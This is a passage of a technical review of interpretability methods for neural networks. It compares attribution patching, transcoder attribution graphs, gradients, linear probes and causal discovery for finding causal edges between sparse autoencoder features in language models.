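Patching needs a separate forward pass for every activation the researcher changes. Attribution patching replaces these passes with a first-order estimate,

Δ̂ = ∇M · δ

where ∇M is the gradient of the measured quantity with respect to the activation. Cirillo and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass for the effects of all components on one measured quantity. The backward pass applies the chain rule from that quantity towards the input. It therefore reaches only activations that come earlier in the computation, and layer order again needs no separate constraint.

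The estimate is exact if M is linear between the old and new activations. For g = max(0, a − 2), it is sometimes exact and sometimes badly wrong:

| Change in a | True change in g | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 to 5 | +2 | +2 |
| 3 to 0 | −1 | −3 |
| 1 to 5 | +3 | 0 |

In the last row, g is inactive at first and its gradient is zero, so the estimate misses the influence completely.

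Zhang and Wang analyse the error for smooth functions. By Taylor's theorem,

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. They divide the size of the quadratic term by the size of Δ̂ to get a reliability score. A score near 1 means that the correction is about as large as the estimate, so the true effect could be close to zero or have the opposite sign.

Calculating the quadratic term takes about three times as much computation as one backward pass. Correcting with only the curvature of the patched component's own activation function takes less computation, but it gave errors above 750%. The curvature of the downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split δ into K steps and correct each one, which reduces their bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². With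 five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

They leave the nonlinearity of the SAE encoder to future work, though it matters when the measured quantity is itself a latent. In the table, the second derivative of g is zero at every starting point, so adding the quadratic term does not change the estimate. Splitting the change into steps would help, because some steps start on the other side of the bend at 2.

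### Reading edges from transcoder weights

Transcoders let researchers calculate edges from known weights. Attention and MLP blocks lie between two SAEs at different layers, and their nonlinearities make one latent's effect on another depend on everything else in the stream. A transcoder replaces the MLP block with features that it writes to the stream linearly.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, do this with cross-layer transcoders. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights with which each position reads from others) and the denominators of the normalisation steps at their values for one prompt. Everything between a source feature s and the pre-activation of a target feature t is then linear, and the edge between them is

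A(s→t) = aₛ w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation. The weight w(s→t) adds up all the linear paths from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder direction, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. If the paths contribute 0.3 through the stream alone and 0.1 through attention, the weight is 0.4. A source activation of 4 then gives an edge of 1.6. Bias terms aside, a target's incoming edges add up to its pre-activation, so each edge is an exact share of it.

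An edge's source is always in an earlier layer and at the same or an earlier token position. This partial order rules out edges that a discovery algorithm would otherwise need listed as forbidden. Ameisen and colleagues find the edges into a feature with a backward pass that starts at the feature and stops at every nonlinearity. The *circuit-tracer* library automates this calculation and lets users test the resulting graph by setting features to chosen values.

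The edges are exact for the replacement model with its frozen parts, but that model may work differently from the original network. When the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model replaced the MLP blocks, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back as extra nodes, so that all outputs match the original model's. But error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show what produced the errors. The effects of perturbing features in the original model generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

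Freezing attention also means that the graph leaves out any influence a feature has by changing what an attention head attends to. For example, when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly through the attention patterns.

### How many passes a full graph needs

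Suppose a prompt activates 50 measured features in each of 12 layers. There are 66 pairs of layers and 50 × 50 = 2,500 feature pairs for each, so 165,000 edges are possible. Testing each edge separately would take one patched forward pass per edge.

But a single patched pass shows how all later features respond to one source. Measuring all the total effects therefore takes one pass per source, or 600 passes per prompt. Recording and restoring the later latents layer by layer gives the direct effects in the same number of passes.

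Gradients work in the opposite direction, because one backward pass gives the first-order effects of all earlier features on one target. To get direct effects, the researcher stops the gradient at the other measured features. A full graph needs about 600 backward passes. (Strictly, 550 passes of either kind are enough for edges between features, because nothing later can respond to the last layer and nothing earlier can affect the first.)

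Longer prompts need more backward passes. Ameisen and colleagues report about 100 active features per token position, so a 20-token prompt would need about 2,000 passes. They note that even short prompts can produce millions of edges. Their pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

### Do observational scores predict interventions?

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compare statistical scores for SAE latents with the effects of changing those latents. They use GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks include naming a country's language and adding two numbers, and the outcome is the log-probability of the correct answer. They select latents on 7,063 prompts and measure effects on 1,755 others.

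Their target is the average first-order effect of a particular intervention,

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

where H contains the activations at the SAE's layer, Δ(H) is the change the intervention makes to them (a vector here, not the effect), and F is the outcome. They prove that observational data generally do not determine α. Suppose two prompts have activations (0, 0) and (1, 0), and consider two possible networks:

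F(x) = x₁

G(x) = x₁ + 5x₂

Both networks give the same outcomes on both prompts, but raising x₂ by 1 has no effect in the first and an effect of 5 in the second. The 5 could be any other number, including a negative one.

The general proof adds a term ζ · (x − x₀) to F, where x₀ is an observed activation vector and ζ is perpendicular to every difference between observed activations. The term is zero on all the data, so every correlation, regression coefficient and conditional independence stays the same. But α changes by the dot product of ζ and the average intervention. Unless this average lies within the directions in which the observed activations vary, the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

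In the experiments, the median steering intervention lay more than 99.9% outside those directions. This is partly because the experiments compared prompts in groups with the same task, answer and length. No group had more than eleven prompts, so its activations could vary in at most ten directions. With many varied prompts, the observed differences might span the whole space, and the proof would no longer apply. The proof also treats F as unknown, but a researcher with the weights can calculate the gradient.

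Guo and colleagues then ask why a linear probe gives the wrong answer. Their probe regresses the outcome on a latent's score at the final token, and they use its slope to predict the effect ρ of an intervention. The gap is exactly

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

- The Stein residual is the difference between the slope across prompts and the average local slope. If x is −1 or 1 and the outcome is x³, the line through the two points has slope 1, but the local slope is 3 at both.
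- The omitted-variable term arises when other activations vary along with the one the probe uses. If two coordinates are always equal and only the second affects the outcome, a probe on the first predicts an effect of 1 per unit. Changing the first alone does nothing.
- The edit-gradient covariance arises when the size of the change and the network's sensitivity vary together. Suppose a latent is 2 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, and the outcome responds to it with slope 1 only when it is active. Setting it to zero changes the outcome by −1 on average, but multiplying the average change of −1 by the average slope of 0.5 gives only −0.5.

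For latents chosen by the size of their probe coefficients, the researchers steered the model by a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction. The gradient had the right sign for all 380 combinations of latent and task, and its size was almost exactly right. The probe coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. The gradient is nearly certain to be accurate for such small steps, so larger steps are a better test. The researchers tested larger steps on latents selected by FDFI, a feature-importance method that accounts for dependence between latents. When the step equalled a latent's maximum activation, the gradient differed from the response by more than half of the gradient's own size for 4% to 24% of the combinations, depending on the model. At five times that step, the error was that large for 65% to 74% of them.

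Setting single latents to zero is a more realistic test. The table shows how often each prediction had the same sign as the measured effect, and the average error in standard deviations of the log-probability:

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Error, gradient | Error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
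| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe's figures are below 50% largely because a prediction of zero counts as a wrong sign. The probe uses only the final token, so it predicts no change whenever the latent is inactive there. Guo and colleagues later tried probes that average over token positions, which almost eliminated predictions of zero. The signs of the new predictions still disagreed with α for 16% to 54% of the combinations, depending on the model and the type of average.

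For example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the latent that FDFI ranked first changes this only to 0.353. Zeroing the one ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403, although this changes the activations only a quarter as much. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, but the held-out comparison is more systematic. In all 28 combinations of model and task, sets of latents chosen by α had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. The advantage of the α sets over sets chosen by FDFI was not statistically clear.

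Guo and colleagues test feature scores and linear probes at one layer, not discovery algorithms with tiers, and they measure effects on the model's answer rather than on later features. A regression on all earlier features could have much smaller errors, because it would control for many of the variables that their single-latent probes omit. It would still have a Stein residual wherever the network's response is curved, and it could not separate features that always vary together.

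## Whether discovery adds anything when the computation is known

A sceptic could argue from three premises that causal discovery algorithms have no place in studying a neural network:

- Researchers know the network's wiring.
- They can set any internal variable to any value.
- Interventions answer causal questions with fewer assumptions than independence tests.

If all three premises are true, running a discovery algorithm on a network's features is at best a noisier way to get a graph that researchers could measure directly. Each premise needs qualifying, but a problem with a premise is a reason to use discovery only if discovery avoids the same problem, and often it doesn't.

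### From wiring to feature edges

The computation graph connects whole vectors, so a researcher who wants edges between latents has to calculate them. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, writes the first-order effects between two SAEs on neighbouring layers as a matrix

W = EJD

where D is the earlier SAE's decoder and E is the later SAE's encoder. J is the Jacobian, which contains the derivatives of the later residual stream with respect to the earlier one. For two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, W has about 1.07 billion entries at a single token position, and there is no reason for most of them to be exactly zero. J also changes from prompt to prompt. Layer order gives the direction of all these possible edges but doesn't show which ones matter.

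Knowing the wiring doesn't tell us which variables to use either. Attention heads, like neurons, respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that some representations span several layers. The choice of unit can determine what an experiment finds. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that zeroing single SAE latents at one layer changed the outputs of models trained on gene activity in single cells. A companion study had removed whole attention heads and MLP layers and found no effect on behaviour.

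None of this favours discovery, because a discovery algorithm also needs someone to choose the variables, and a researcher who knows the wiring usually has the weights too, which determine W for every prompt.

### Changing one feature at a time

Adding a latent's decoder direction to the activation vector changes a single feature only if that direction corresponds to something the model uses. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that this can't be assumed. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same data and found that about a third of the larger SAE's latents were absent from the smaller one. Cirillo and colleagues also note that an SAE is not guaranteed to contain the concept of interest.

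Even a successful patch can be misleading. In another case that Lin and Liu discuss, Makelov and colleagues patched what seemed to be the right direction for a feature, and the model's behaviour changed as expected. But activating an orthogonal direction in the same subspace had the same effect. Without this second test, the first result would have suggested that the model relies on the patched direction.

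If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, nobody can tell from the data whether a variable represents one or the other. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares this problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

Interventions may be able to separate two latents that always occur together in text, because a researcher can change one without the other. The resulting state may be unnatural, but a discovery algorithm cannot separate the two latents at all. Its arrows also assume that one latent can change alone, since A → B means that B would respond if A alone changed.

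### The assumptions behind an intervention

Joshi and colleagues sort causal claims into the three rungs of Judea Pearl's ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If an activation predicts refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, then the activation affects refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows whether the model would have refused a particular prompt it complied with if the activation had been different.

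Patching a set of components shows that changing them is sufficient to shift the output, but not that they are necessary or that no others could do the same. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which researchers in the field may use only by convention.

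Counterfactuals, the top rung, are easier to establish for a network than for a medical patient. A researcher can run the same prompt twice and change one activation the second time, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient two treatments from the same starting point. If the forward pass has no randomness, the second run appears to show exactly what would have happened with the changed activation. The researcher still has to specify what stays fixed, and Joshi and colleagues treat it as an open question when patching and counterfactuals coincide.

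Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind claims based on activation patching:

- The targeted components account for all the causal pathways.
- Patching does not activate parallel circuits that are normally dormant.
- The metric reflects the property that the researcher cares about.

They looked for such assumptions in ten well-known papers, with one person doing the coding. None had a section on them, six discussed them partially, and five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two. A second audit, of 30 papers with two coders, also found no dedicated sections. It adds little to the first because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, where such a section would not appear.

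Both position papers criticise drawing claims about a mechanism from a measured effect, but measuring the effect itself requires very few assumptions. If a researcher adds 2 to latent A on a given prompt and latent B rises by 0.6, that result holds whatever else is true of the network. Reaching a comparable conclusion by running PC on recorded activations requires the causal Markov assumption, faithfulness, causal sufficiency and correct independence tests. Claiming that the resulting graph is *the* mechanism would also require Lin and Liu's assumptions. The sceptic's third premise is therefore correct as a comparison, although interventions also rest on some assumptions.

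### One behaviour, many circuits

Interventions can also fail to give a unique answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network is small enough to test every possible circuit with everything else removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly.

They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. For example, XOR can be "A or B, but not both", or "A without B, or B without A". On average, 535.8 interpretations were consistent with a circuit's activations, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm's variables would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

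As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to four, reduced the number, perhaps because it left less of the network unused. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Language models are too large for an exhaustive search, but results from Pythia models suggest a similar pattern. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract circuits from these models, and the circuits differed in structure but not reliably in function. Their method can find real differences, since it detected that small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue used different components for each rule. They suggest repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

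The search finds many circuits in the XOR network because it only requires a subset that is sufficient by itself, and many subsets are. The network still has only one computation graph, and changing a given neuron on a given input has only one effect.

Causal discovery from activations would not narrow down the sufficient subsets of neurons. Without added noise, the two inputs determine every neuron's activation exactly, so independence tests would fail. Even a perfect causal graph over all the neurons would not show which sufficient subset should be called the circuit.

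Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that several incompatible explanations may all be good enough for prediction and control, and in their experiments, preferring the sparsest one didn't narrow them to a single explanation. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require identifying only the right subspace, whereas editing a piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual variables within it.

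### Choosing what to patch

The most practical use of discovery is to shortlist edges for patching. Patching can remove false edges from the shortlist, but it can't add missing ones. Because PC tends to find too few edges, a regression with a weak sparsity penalty would be safer than PC.

A sceptic would reply that gradients already provide a shortlist, and Guo and colleagues found that they predict the effects of interventions much better than linear probes do. The compute required depends on the number of prompts and target features. In the earlier example with 600 active features, a full graph takes about 600 backward passes per prompt, or about six million over 10,000 prompts, whereas recording activations for a regression takes 10,000 forward passes. But a gradient is an exact derivative on each prompt, so an average over 50 prompts may be enough, which would reduce the total to about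 30,000 backward passes. For a single target feature, those 50 prompts would require only 50 backward passes.

CircuitLasso matched the benchmark results of attribution methods in less time, which is the best evidence that regression can compete when the graph is large. But its results are mostly for whole components in small models with known circuits.

Gradients also miss some effects in Top-k SAEs. The usual attribution graph predicts how each pre-activation changes but holds the set of active latents fixed. In Li's tests on five public pairs of Top-k SAEs for Pythia models, zeroing one latent changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Latents that switched on or off accounted for most of the total change.

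Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every pre-activation and then picks the top k again. Li measures error as a fraction of the true change, so 0 is perfect and predicting no change scores 1. For one Pythia-70M pair, the margin graph reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121.

Two of Li's other results favour running the intervention directly. Exact recomputation was faster than the margin graph at every number of interventions Li timed, and on a graphics processor the margin graph took 3.5 times as long. The more accurate latent values also gave worse predictions of the model's output on a subject-verb agreement task, because latents that switch on or off imply a larger change in the activation vector than the model makes. Some of the apparent strength of edges between latents therefore comes from the SAE's cut-off.

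### Describing many prompts

A patching result applies to one prompt, whereas a discovered graph summarises thousands, but researchers can also average patching effects or attributions over many prompts. Averages hide effects that change sign. If raising A increases B by 1 on half of the prompts and decreases it by 1 on the rest, the average effect is zero, and a linear regression can miss the edge too. With patching, however, the researcher has the individual effects and can average their absolute values instead, which gives 1.

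Averaged effects do not show which features tend to occur together because of the text. A researcher may want to know this, for example to predict a latent's value from others without using the model, or to study how a corpus relates two concepts. An undirected graph or a regression can answer such questions, but interventions on the network can't, because the dependence comes from the prompts. The result is easy to mistake for a map of the network's computation, as the single-layer edges in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* illustrate.

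### Working without the model

Some analysts have a model's activations but not the model itself, for instance because a company has shared recordings and kept the weights private. They can't patch or compute gradients, so their only options may be regression on earlier layers, or FCI if they want to allow for unmeasured causes. Layer order is especially valuable here because they can get it from a description of the architecture alone.

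The sceptic can reply that few people have only recorded activations to work with, since anyone who can record them can normally also run the model. Guo and colleagues' proof is also most relevant in this case, because without gradients an analyst cannot rule out that the network responds differently in directions the recorded prompts did not cover. The edges are then predictions that someone with access to the model should check.

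Such checks can be weaker when the original inputs were not saved. The single-cell researchers also patched latents in the model scGPT, but they had not kept the original gene expression values when they extracted the activations. They had to set every gene to 1.0 and found a much weaker causal signal, which they attribute to this substitution. Storing the exact inputs with the activations would make the substitution unnecessary.

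### Finding higher-level variables

Discovery might also help find better variables than individual latents. Standard algorithms such as PC can't do this, because they take the variables as given. Causal representation learning tries to learn the variables and their graph together, but Joshi and colleagues note that its guarantees typically require data from several interventions on those variables.

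Some methods use natural variation instead. Sparse shift autoencoders, for example, learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. In theory they recover the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic change together in every pair, the method learns a mixture of the two.

Another approach is to propose an algorithm and test it by intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, inserts the internal state from a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 matches this way, so passing the test doesn't show that an algorithm is the only one that fits.

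Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid naming an algorithm altogether. They test whether two models share one in three steps:

1. Make variants of each model by changing components that don't affect the behaviour.
2. Compare internal representations between each model and its variants, and between the two models.
3. Score the pair near 1 if the differences between models are no larger than those among variants, and near 0 if they are clearly larger.

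In one test, hand-built transformers checked whether a list of ten numbers was a permutation, using four algorithms based on sorting and two based on counting. Pairs of sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01. On the indirect object task, pairs of models within the GPT-2 and Pythia families averaged 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 for pairs across the two families. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. The method depends on interventions to find the irrelevant components, so it supports the sceptic more than it supports discovery from recorded data.

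### Combining interventions with layer order

Some discovery algorithms accept a mixture of observational and experimental data. In most fields, experiments are valuable partly because they orient edges. Layer order already orients every edge between layers, so experiments on network features only need to show which edges exist.

Interventions can measure the effect of one feature on another even when a common cause is missing from the data. In the earlier example, an unmeasured signal u drives both x in layer 5 and y in layer 7, so regressing y on x gives an effect of 0.5 even though x has no effect on y. Suppose a researcher adds a random number r to x on each prompt. Since r is independent of u, regressing y on r gives zero. If x raised y by 0.3 per unit, the same regression would give 0.3. The random number is an instrumental variable, which a transformer's own features rarely provide.

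Discovery methods could then reduce the number of experiments. Suppose a layer has 1,000 candidate latents and each latent in the next layer depends on about ten of them. Changing the candidates one at a time takes 1,000 passes per prompt. If the researcher instead changes all of them at once by random amounts, a lasso regression can in principle find the ten that a given latent depends on with roughly 100 passes, and the same passes can be reused for every latent in the next layer.

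That estimate assumes linear responses without noise. Large simultaneous changes would interact and could push the network into states that no text produces. For small changes, a backward pass gives the exact first-order effects on one later latent, so random changes would save passes only if the researcher wanted edges into more than about 100 latents. Applying discovery methods to random changes is still more promising than running them on recorded activations alone, because the randomisation removes the problem of hidden common causes.

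### A processor with known wiring

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested standard data analysis methods from neuroscience on a processor that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, used in early home computers, with all 3,510 of its switching transistors, and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its "behaviours". They could record and manipulate everything, and they checked whether the methods would recover what engineering students learn about the chip.

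One of these methods was Granger causality. A signal X Granger-causes a signal Y if the past of X improves predictions of Y beyond what Y's own past provides. This is close to tiered discovery, because each moment acts as a tier and arrows can only point forward in time. Jonas and Kording averaged transistor activity over five regions of the chip and looked for Granger causality between the regions.

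The analysis correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator and that the decoders affect the status bits. But in Donkey Kong it also found an influence between two parts of the decoder that work independently. A shared cause, such as the instruction being decoded, could explain this error. In Pitfall, the analysis missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Using time order ruled out arrows into the past but didn't prevent these errors.

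Interventions were also misleading. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on. In 1,560 cases none of the games would start, and in 186 cases exactly one failed. Disabling some of the 186 stopped only Donkey Kong, but these transistors are parts of simple circuits, such as adders, that aren't specific to any game. Calling them "Donkey Kong transistors" would therefore be wrong, even though the measured effects were correct. Jonas and Kording think that disabling transistors would reveal more if the processor were repeating a single operation, which is an argument for using narrow, carefully designed prompts in experiments on language models.

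The comparison with language models is imperfect in both directions. Several things made the processor analysis harder than it had to be:

- Regional averages mix many unrelated signals, whereas SAE latents are an attempt to separate them.
- The accumulator and registers influence each other, but a forward pass has no such loops.
- The recordings covered only ten seconds of each game, whereas a researcher can run a language model on millions of varied prompts.

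The processor is tiny by comparison, though, and has clearly separated modules with known functions. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, and a study of five regions can't establish how well tiered regression would work on thousands of latents. The study does show that researchers can have complete recordings, a correct order and unlimited interventions and still lack a useful description of the computation.

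Brains and neural networks may be more alike in their redundancy. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses a finding by Kispersky and colleagues that the mechanisms that keep neural circuits working when their properties change also make Granger causality fail. Patching one feature at a time has a similar weakness, as in the earlier example of a feature with two sufficient causes.

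### Which method suits which question

When the weights are available, causal discovery adds nothing to what we can learn from them about how one feature affects another. It is most useful when the weights are unavailable, when the question is about dependence in the text, or when analysing randomised interventions.

| Question | Access available | Method with the best support |
|---|---|---|
| Could feature A influence feature B at all? | Description of the architecture | Check for a path in the computation graph |
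| What happens to B on this prompt if A changes? | Weights and inputs | Activation patching, or path patching for the direct effect |
| Which of many earlier features affect B? | Weights and inputs | Gradients for a shortlist, then patching |
| How strong is the effect across many prompts? | Weights and inputs | Average the individual effects and their absolute values |
| Which edges exist between two large sets of features? | Weights and inputs | Gradients or regression for a shortlist, then patching; randomised changes are promising but less tested |
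| Which components are enough for a behaviour? | Weights and inputs | Repeated circuit searches, keeping the edges found in most runs |
| Do two models use the same algorithm? | Weights of both models | Compare representations across variants that preserve the behaviour |
| Which earlier features may influence B? | Stored activations from several layers, no weights | Regression on all earlier layers, with edges treated as hypotheses |
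| Could a hidden common cause explain an edge? | Stored activations, no weights | FCI with layer order, although it may leave the edge ambiguous |
| Which concepts occur together in the text? | Stored activations from one or more layers | Undirected dependence graph without layer order |
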